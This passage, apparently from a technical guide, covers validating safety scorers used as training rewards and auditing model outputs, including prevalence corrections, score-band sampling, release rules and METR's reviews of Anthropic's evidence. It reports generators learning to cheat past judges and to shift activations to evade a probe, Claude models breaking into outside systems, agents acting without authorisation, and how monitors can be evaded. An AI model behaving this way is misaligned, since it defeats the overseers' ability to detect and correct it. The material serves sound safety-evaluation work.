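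The study has other limits. Both generators are small, and Lee and colleagues trained only small sets of added weights, using one algorithm and mostly two runs per reward. They set only the first stage's rule in advance, so the criteria for the later stages still need testing on new data. Two of the four runs that needed a human audit didn't get one. The reference judges may share Jev's errors. If Jev and both reference judges pass the same harmful response, it counts as harmless in every measurement except the human audit.

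### Rechecking when the scorer changes

A commercial scorer may change during or between a generator's training runs. Lee and colleagues recommend that when the provider releases a new version, the developer repeat the second stage on all the test responses and check that the existing threshold still meets the 95% rule. The developer should then repeat the third stage on a generator trained with the new version. If a different scorer replaces the old one, the developer should repeat all four stages.

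Rescoring 4,324 labelled items with a new version of Jev cost 14 cents. The new version's verdicts matched the old version's on 98.2% to 99.3% of the items in each data set, and it had 29 confident misses instead of 30. Lee and colleagues kept the existing threshold because 97.3% of the new version's confident verdicts were correct at that threshold. Applying the selection rule again would have lowered the threshold to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 calibration examples.

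Agreement on old outputs doesn't guarantee similar behaviour in training, because the generator can produce outputs that the test set doesn't contain. Lee and colleagues used the old version with Llama and the new one with Qwen, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the new version in training.

### Why sharply peaked scores make poor rewards

Guard models often give nearly every response a probability of being unsafe that is close to 0 or 1. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scores work for filtering but provide too little information for training. For example, if a threat has a 99.9% probability of being unsafe and a mild insult 99.8%, a generator that replaces threats with mild insults gains almost no reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that training is slow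 when the reward varies little across the answers the generator currently writes, no matter how accurate the reward is.

GRPO's rescaling helps only if such small differences in score reflect real differences in risk. If a refusal scores 0.0001 worse than a harmful answer by chance, GRPO magnifies that error too.

Jiang and colleagues address this with a scorer that reads a written safety policy and learns how strict it is. For each kind of harm, a language model lists more specific violations, ranks them by severity and writes several versions of the rule. A strict rule on violence might forbid all fight scenes, while a lenient one might forbid only scenes with severed limbs. Jiang and colleagues keep a pair of rules only if they can be 95% confident that the stricter rule flags over 95% of what the lenient one flags.

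The scorer then learns to give the same response a higher safety score under the lenient rule than under the strict one. It also learns from ordinary safe and unsafe labels, and since both parts of the training are supervised, the scorer itself needs no reinforcement learning. The scorer was well calibrated on responses from BeaverTails, with an error of 0.017 on a smoothed version of ECE, compared with 0.119 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.092 for ShieldGemma. On WildGuardMix, its error of 0.047 was no better than ShieldGemma's 0.042.

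The scorer also ranked severity better than Llama Guard 3. It picked the safer case in 78% of pairs made with strict and lenient rules for BeaverTails, while Llama Guard 3 did so in 65%. The test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the result shows that the scorer learned the intended ordering. It doesn't show that the scorer would match another team's idea of severity.

Jiang and colleagues then used three scorers to train Mistral-7B under the policies of several imagined organisations. The table shows the reinforcement learning results for an Arab book publisher.

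| Scorer used as the reward | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.622 | 4.456 | 2.756 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted with the policy | 0.916 | 3.800 | 3.475 |
| The configurable scorer | 0.766 | 4.750 | 3.603 |

For all five organisations, the configurable scorer produced the most helpful generator and the best combined result, but the prompted Llama model produced a safer generator. An operator that cares mainly about preventing harm might therefore prefer the prompted model, despite its lower combined result.

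Reward hacking remains a risk even when the scores are better spread. Jiang and colleagues say they did not study it, so their results don't show whether the generator learned to write harmful answers that the configurable scorer passes. A developer would still need to run the third and fourth stages of Lee and colleagues' validation.

### A separate scorer for audits

A developer who trains a generator on one scorer's output should audit the generator with a second scorer that makes different errors. Coming from a different company is only weak evidence that it does. Of Jev's 30 confident misses, Llama Guard 3 also confidently missed 15 and would have flagged or referred the other 15. If its errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have flagged or referred about 27.

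Training the generator can also make a scorer less accurate even if that scorer wasn't used in the training. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiment, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which the generator had never trained against, dropped by 30% to 34% on the same outputs. They were still better at finding cheating than the original judge, but much worse than their accuracy before training suggested. The developer therefore has to use human labels to measure the auditor's recall on outputs from the trained generator.

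An auditor that uses different information from the scorer may share fewer of its errors. For example, if a text scorer supplies the reward, a classifier that reads the generator's activations could serve as the auditor. That classifier should not also supply the reward. When Wong and colleagues penalised cheating that such a classifier detected, the generator's activations shifted so that the classifier gave its cheating lower scores. Discarding the flagged answers instead of penalising them prevented this shift, but the generator still learned to cheat in ways that the classifier had missed from the start.

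Even if the auditor is kept out of the reward, using it to choose between training runs can make the final audit less reliable. Suppose a developer trains 20 generators and keeps the one that the auditor flags least. That generator may be the safest, or the auditor may be worst at detecting its harmful outputs. The developer can instead use one scorer as the reward, another to choose between runs, and a third, together with human labels, for the final audit.

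## Auditing past outputs and deciding on release

An operator can audit stored outputs to find the worst ones or to estimate how common harm is, and these tasks need different samples. To find the worst outputs, reviewers should start with the highest scores. Harm is far more common among those outputs than in all traffic, so reviewers can't use them to estimate the overall rate. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate but contains few harmful outputs when harm is rare.

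### Ordering the review queue

Probability times severity, the simplest priority score, ignores how long each output takes to read. Reviewers with a fixed number of hours will cover the most expected harm if they also divide by reading time:

priority = probability × severity / minutes of review

The table applies this formula to four invented outputs, with severity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Output | Probability | Severity | Minutes | Probability × severity | Priority |
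|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible encouragement of self-harm | 0.30 | 80 | 3 | 24 | 8.0 |
| Crude insult | 0.95 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Script for a romance scam | 0.60 | 40 | 4 | 24 | 6.0 |
| Laboratory method that might help make a toxin | 0.05 | 100 | 40 | 5 | 0.1 |

The insult ranks second because a reviewer can deal with it in 30 seconds. In a busy queue, reviewers might never get to the laboratory method, although missing it could do the most damage. An operator can avoid this by reserving some specialist hours for the top severity band and using the formula for everything else. The severity scale may also need to be much steeper, since few people would accept that 25 insults are as bad as one set of instructions for a toxin.

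### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic fills such a queue at very little cost. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction telling Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation includes a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The user never sees this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

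The method takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and its computations are still in memory. A separate guard model would have to process the conversation from the start, along with the safety policy. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, self-assessment adds less than 2% to the cost of running the model. The original Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7%.

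Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to write example assessments, and Claude learned to reproduce them. The loss covered only the assessment, so Claude didn't learn to imitate the harmful messages in the examples. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning with six reward terms, which covered the format, the verdict, the category, the subcategory, whether Claude had refused, and how close its priority score was to Claude Mythos Preview's. The headline results describe the model after both stages, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning added.

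At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. In a test of four model sizes, the share flagged rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. 凤凰网 also reports that removing all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data barely reduced recall on the missing category. This suggests that Claude was using its general knowledge of harm and not just patterns in its training examples.

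Since June 2026, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. In one case, it flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. It has also recorded cases where Claude, working as an agent, took actions the user hadn't authorised.

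Self-assessment works much less well as a live filter. When Anthropic tested it this way, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker can see which request failed and try another wording. In an audit, attackers don't find out that Claude has flagged them. Each night the system groups the flags by customer, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team.

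Grouping also removes many false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, an ordinary account with 100 conversations a day will get one false flag a day on average, but will get five or more on fewer than one day in 250. This assumes that false flags are independent, which they won't be for a security company whose staff discuss attacks all day. Anthropic handles such customers by adding a description of their permitted work to the instruction, so that Claude flags only what falls outside that work.

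Because the verdict is about the request, an operator auditing outputs should look first at flagged conversations in which Claude didn't refuse. But Claude also records whether it refused, and a model that deceives its user could lie in its assessment too. Self-assessment is therefore better at catching misconduct by users than misconduct by the model.

### Why agreement with a classifier is not recall

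The 78% is a rate of agreement with another classifier, which also misses some harmful conversations. If that classifier catches 80% of them and all its flags are correct, self-assessment catches 78% of that 80%, or 62% of the total. Its true recall is 78% if it does equally well on the remaining 20%, and 62% if it catches none of them. The lower figure is more plausible if the classifier misses the same kinds of conversations as the model that taught Claude.

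The false positive rate can be misleading in the opposite direction. If the classifier's labels also determine which conversations count as harmless, every harmful conversation that only self-assessment catches will count as a false alarm, so its most useful discoveries will make its measured performance worse. To measure true recall, people have to label conversations independently of both systems, including some that neither flagged.

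### Deciding which records to search

An audit can also miss cases because it covers too few records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and staff found a fourth incident there only while preparing records for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

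Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search with a recall of only 50% would still find all four about 6% of the time. As in any cascade, Claude also couldn't find incidents in the 98% of transcripts that the first stage filtered out.

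The audit of contractors' chats after Anthropic's filter failure shows how context can explain most flags. The Next Web reports that of the 1,197 flagged transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the testers' transcripts chosen at random, and from this the company concluded that there was no concerning misuse.

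Reading flagged transcripts can't show how many harmful ones the scorer missed. The scorer raised only 1,197 flags across about 133 million exchanges, fewer than a false positive rate of 0.001% would produce on its own, so the main uncertainty is its recall. The safeguard testers know which of their conversations asked for dangerous biology, so Anthropic could estimate recall by checking what share of those the scorer flagged. This estimate could be too high, because real misuse may be less obvious than a test.

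### Correcting the flag rate

To estimate how common harm is, an operator has to correct the flag rate for the scorer's errors. Let f be the flag rate, r the recall, a the false positive rate and π the prevalence, meaning the true share of outputs that are harmful. The flags consist of the harmful outputs that the scorer catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

f = rπ + a(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

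π = (f − a) / (r − a)

This correction dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. The correction fails when recall equals the false positive rate, because the scorer then flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so its flags contain no information about harm.

In the running example of a million outputs, the scorer flags 1.089%. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the correction gives the true prevalence:

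π = (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001

If the false positive rate is 0.9%, the same flag rate implies a prevalence of about 0.21%, more than twice the original estimate of 0.10%. If it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative, which is impossible. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate can therefore make the result useless. Recall matters much less, since lowering it from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

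Measuring a false positive rate near 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 38,000 labelled harmless outputs. Even then, the estimated prevalence could be anywhere from zero to about 0.21%. The correction works much better when harm is common. If the scorer flags 28% of outputs, changing the false positive rate from 1% to 0.9% raises the estimated prevalence only from 30.3% to 30.4%.

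### When the error rates are themselves estimates

An operator never knows the scorer's exact error rates, so the confidence interval for prevalence has to include the uncertainty in them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides an interval for the corrected estimate and an adaptive way to divide the labelling budget to shorten it. With a prevalence of 0.1%, nearly all the labels should go to harmless outputs, because a one-point error in the false positive rate shifts the estimate by about 1.1 points, while a one-point error in recall shifts it by about 0.001 points.

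*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses simulation to calculate an interval for its corrected prevalence. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it was right about 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The study then recalculated the corrected prevalence 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new error rates consistent with those counts, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Sampling whole papers matters because pairs from one paper resemble each other, just as outputs from one user do.

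Ninety-four negative examples are enough when positives are common, but far too few when harm is rare. The measured false positive rate is 3.2%, and its standard error of 1.8 percentage points is 18 times a prevalence of 0.1%. This kind of simulation also fails when the scorer makes no errors on the labelled set. If it catches 20 harmful outputs out of 20, every simulated recall will be 100%, as if the scorer could never miss. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by drawing the error rates from a distribution that allows for errors not yet seen. With 20 out of 20, the average recall would be 97.6%.

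An interval can't correct for a judge that misses most defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of agents that handle transactions, shows how large the undercount can be. If a judge has a recall of 20% and no false alarms, a flag rate of 10% means that 50% of cases are defective. The formula can't make this correction if the judge flags nothing, because there may be no defects or the judge may be unable to recognise them. Only independent human labels can distinguish the two.

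Raw model counts can also be far too high. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model looked for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 UK police incident logs. Correcting the counts with human labels lowered the estimate for every type of vulnerability, because the model was too sensitive. The corrected estimates still had wide intervals, especially for the rarer types.

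All these corrections assume that the scorer has the same error rates on the audited outputs as on the labelled ones. An operator that measures recall on blatant examples from a public test set, then applies that figure to subtle misuse in its own traffic, will underestimate how much harm there is.

### Sampling within score bands

An operator that labels a random sample of its own traffic doesn't need error rates measured elsewhere. Prediction-powered inference estimates the rate of harmful outputs by taking the scorer's flag rate on all outputs and adding the average difference between the human labels and the scorer's flags in the sample. The basic form of this method does badly when harm is rare, because the scorer's many false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. With 10,000 labels in the running example, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, compared with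 0.03 for counting the harmful outputs in the sample without using the scorer.

Sampling within score bands makes better use of the scorer. The operator divides the outputs into bands by score and labels a random sample from each. Multiplying the harmful share of each sample by the size of its band gives an estimate of how many outputs in the band are harmful. In the table, people label 5,000 of the million outputs, which takes about 83 hours at one minute each. The upper bounds hold for all three bands together with at least 95% confidence.

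| Score | Outputs | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful outputs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and above | 10,890 | 500 | 41 | 893 | about 1,220 |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 39,110 | 1,500 | 3 | 78 | about 240 |
| Below 0.1 | 950,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | about 1,300 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 44 | 971 | about 2,760 |

The estimated prevalence is 0.097%, close to the true 0.1%. Without the weights, the operator would divide 44 by 5,000 and get 0.88%, about nine times too high. The upper bound is 0.28%, and nearly half of it comes from the band where nobody found any harm.

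That band contributes so much because a clean sample can't rule out rare harm in a very large group. If people label n random outputs and find none harmful, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share is about 3/n. For 3,000 unflagged outputs, that is 0.1%. In the running example, 0.1% of the 989,110 unflagged outputs is about 989, more than the 900 harmful outputs the scorer catches, so recall could be as low as 48%.

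A plain random sample of 5,000 outputs would typically contain five harmful ones and give an upper bound of 0.21%, which is lower than the bound from the three bands. Adding the bands' separate bounds is cautious because it assumes that the samples underestimated the share of harmful outputs in every band at once. But the plain sample's estimate would be almost three times as noisy, and five harmful outputs are too few to show much about where the scorer fails. An operator that mainly needs an upper bound may prefer the plain sample, while one that also wants to improve the scorer will learn more from the bands.

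The operator can also split the lowest band with a different scorer and label more of the outputs on which the two scorers disagree. It still needs to label a random sample of the outputs that both scorers rate as safe.

### A release rule

Before releasing a new generator, a team can run prompts from recent traffic through it, score the answers and label a sample of them. The release rule should set the highest acceptable rate of harmful outputs, and the team should compare that limit with the upper confidence bound, not the estimate. If the million outputs in the table came from a new generator, it would pass with a limit of 0.3%, because its upper bound is 0.28%, but fail with a limit of 0.2%, even though the estimate is only half that limit.

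The team should write down the limit, the prompts, the labelling rules and the sample size before it sees any results. Otherwise it may be tempted to raise the limit or reclassify borderline cases. It may also keep adding labels until the generator passes, which increases the chance of releasing a generator that exceeds the limit. If the team wants the option of a second batch, it can plan for two tests and allow each a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%.

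Replayed prompts also predict live behaviour imperfectly. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for simulating deployment before release, based on about 1.3 million conversations. A note in *the perilous state of frontier ai* gives the method's median error as a factor of 1.5 and the lowest rate it can estimate as about one in 200,000 messages. If a generator's predicted rate is 0.2%, a 1.5-fold error would put the live rate at 0.13% or 0.3%, and half the predictions would be further off. The release limit should therefore leave some margin, and the team has to audit outputs again after release.

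When comparing the new generator with the old one, the team should score both sets of answers with the same version of the scorer. Otherwise, a scorer update that lowers the false positive rate from 1% to 0.8% would make any new generator look safer. The team should also keep the safety policy, the question wording and the threshold the same.

### When the scorer's error exceeds the difference

A scorer's error rates can differ between generators, so using the same version for both doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose two generators each answer the same 100,000 prompts, and the scorer flags 1.30% of the old generator's answers and 1.10% of the new one's, a gap too large to be chance. If the scorer has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% on the old generator's answers, that generator's corrected rate of harm is 0.34%. The new generator's corrected rate depends on the scorer's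 false positive rate on its answers, which nobody has measured.

| False positive rate on the new generator's answers | Its estimated rate of harm | Change from the old generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.11% | down by two thirds |
| 0.9% | 0.22% | down by a third |
| 0.8% | 0.34% | no change |
| 0.7% | 0.45% | up by a third |

The false positive rate could easily fall to 0.8% if the new generator used fewer alarming phrases in harmless answers. The apparent improvement would then come entirely from a change in style.

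People can settle much of this by labeling the two generators' 2,400 flagged answers, which takes only about 40 hours. The annotators shouldn't know which generator wrote which answer. Suppose they find 303 harmful answers from each generator, along with 997 false alarms from the old one and 797 from the new one. The new generator is more pleasant to use with a filter, but there is no evidence that it is safer. Its 303 confirmed harmful answers already exceed a limit of 0.3%, not counting any the scorer missed.

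The annotators also need to label both generators' unflagged answers to a shared random set of prompts, in case the scorer misses more of the new generator's harmful answers. Even if 3,000 labeled answers from each generator are all clean, the scorer could still have missed almost 100 harmful answers from either one, so the comparison can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* found the same weakness in real data. It compared test conditions in an interactive evaluation of language models, with 300 labels for each condition. The table shows the effect of allowing an error of up to five percentage points in each condition's measured rate.

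| Measured difference | Range with errors of up to 5 points per condition | Changed labels that would erase it |
|---|---|---|
| +2.3 points | −7.7 to +12.3 | 7 |
| +7.0 points | −3.0 to +17.0 | 21 |
| −16.7 points | −26.7 to −6.7 | 50 |

Only the largest difference keeps its sign after allowing for possible errors in the labels. The errors for two conditions can point in opposite directions, so a difference has to be more than twice the possible error in each for its sign to hold. A second model's labels gave similar differences, but two models can share the same mistakes. The study also corrects each condition with its own recall and false positive rate, but only where the calibration examples resemble the data being compared. A team comparing generators should likewise measure the scorer's errors separately on each generator's answers.

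### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

A company that audits its own generator also chooses which evidence to publish. Anthropic plans to issue a risk report on its models and safeguards every three to six months. The August 2026 report includes an appendix on how the company monitors its staff's use of Claude and how it tests that monitoring.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that evidence for METR. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring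 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Limited capability is a weak basis for deciding on future releases, because later models may be more capable. Evidence about monitoring would be better if it covered what the monitor missed as well as what it caught, just as an audit needs samples of the unflagged outputs. A public report that leaves out the misses can make recall look much better than it is.

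The review was itself limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't examine the underlying records. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on a different section of the February report, about the risk from models that automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Among other problems, Anthropic had used a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. Readers need the individual responses, not just a summary, to find that kind of mistake.

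Even an evaluator with more access may be unable to publish what it sees. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore at least see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

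In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the evaluators. Otherwise a company could hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time make full openness impossible. For an audit of risk scores, a company could publish the number of outputs, labels and harmful cases in each score band without revealing any conversations, so it would have little reason to withhold the figures that matter most for recall.

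Anthropic also gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review the August report. According to The Next Web, the model took 24 minutes and found one section more reassuring than the full record justified. It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. A model can search far more records than a visiting evaluator can, but this one was assessing its own developer's claims about models like itself, so it can't replace an independent evaluator.

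### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor needs enough records to recalculate the company's figures and to notice what the figures leave out.

| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| A count of all outputs, with the generator version and the product or tool each came from | Find outputs that have no score |
| The raw score, scorer version, safety policy and exact prompt | Reproduce scores and try other thresholds |
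| The threshold in force, the action taken, and any exemption or time-out | Separate the scorer's misses from failures of the filter |
| The score band of each labelled output and its chance of selection | Recalculate the weighted estimate |
| Every annotator's label before any discussion | Measure disagreement and look for errors |
| The dated release rule and sampling plan, with all later changes | Check that the team set the limit before seeing the results |
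| Harmful outputs reported by users, testers or the press | Test recall on cases that the scorer didn't select |

The raw score is essential because a stored verdict of "safe" could have come from a score of 0.01 or 0.69. Auditors can easily lose track of each output's chance of being selected, for example when a reviewer adds a few interesting cases to a random sample. Those cases can stay in the review queue, but the auditor has to leave them out of the estimate.

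The auditor should draw the sample from the complete list of outputs rather than accept one from the company. The list, like the count of outputs, should come from a system separate from the filter. The company should also keep the text of the outputs, since Anthropic could audit its eleven-month gap only because it had kept the transcripts.

Keeping every conversation for years would create a serious privacy risk. An operator can instead keep scores and counts for a long time, delete most of the text on a fixed schedule, and store the labelled sample separately with strict access rules. The operator then has to draw and label the sample before deleting the text, because later audits cannot recover deleted unflagged outputs.
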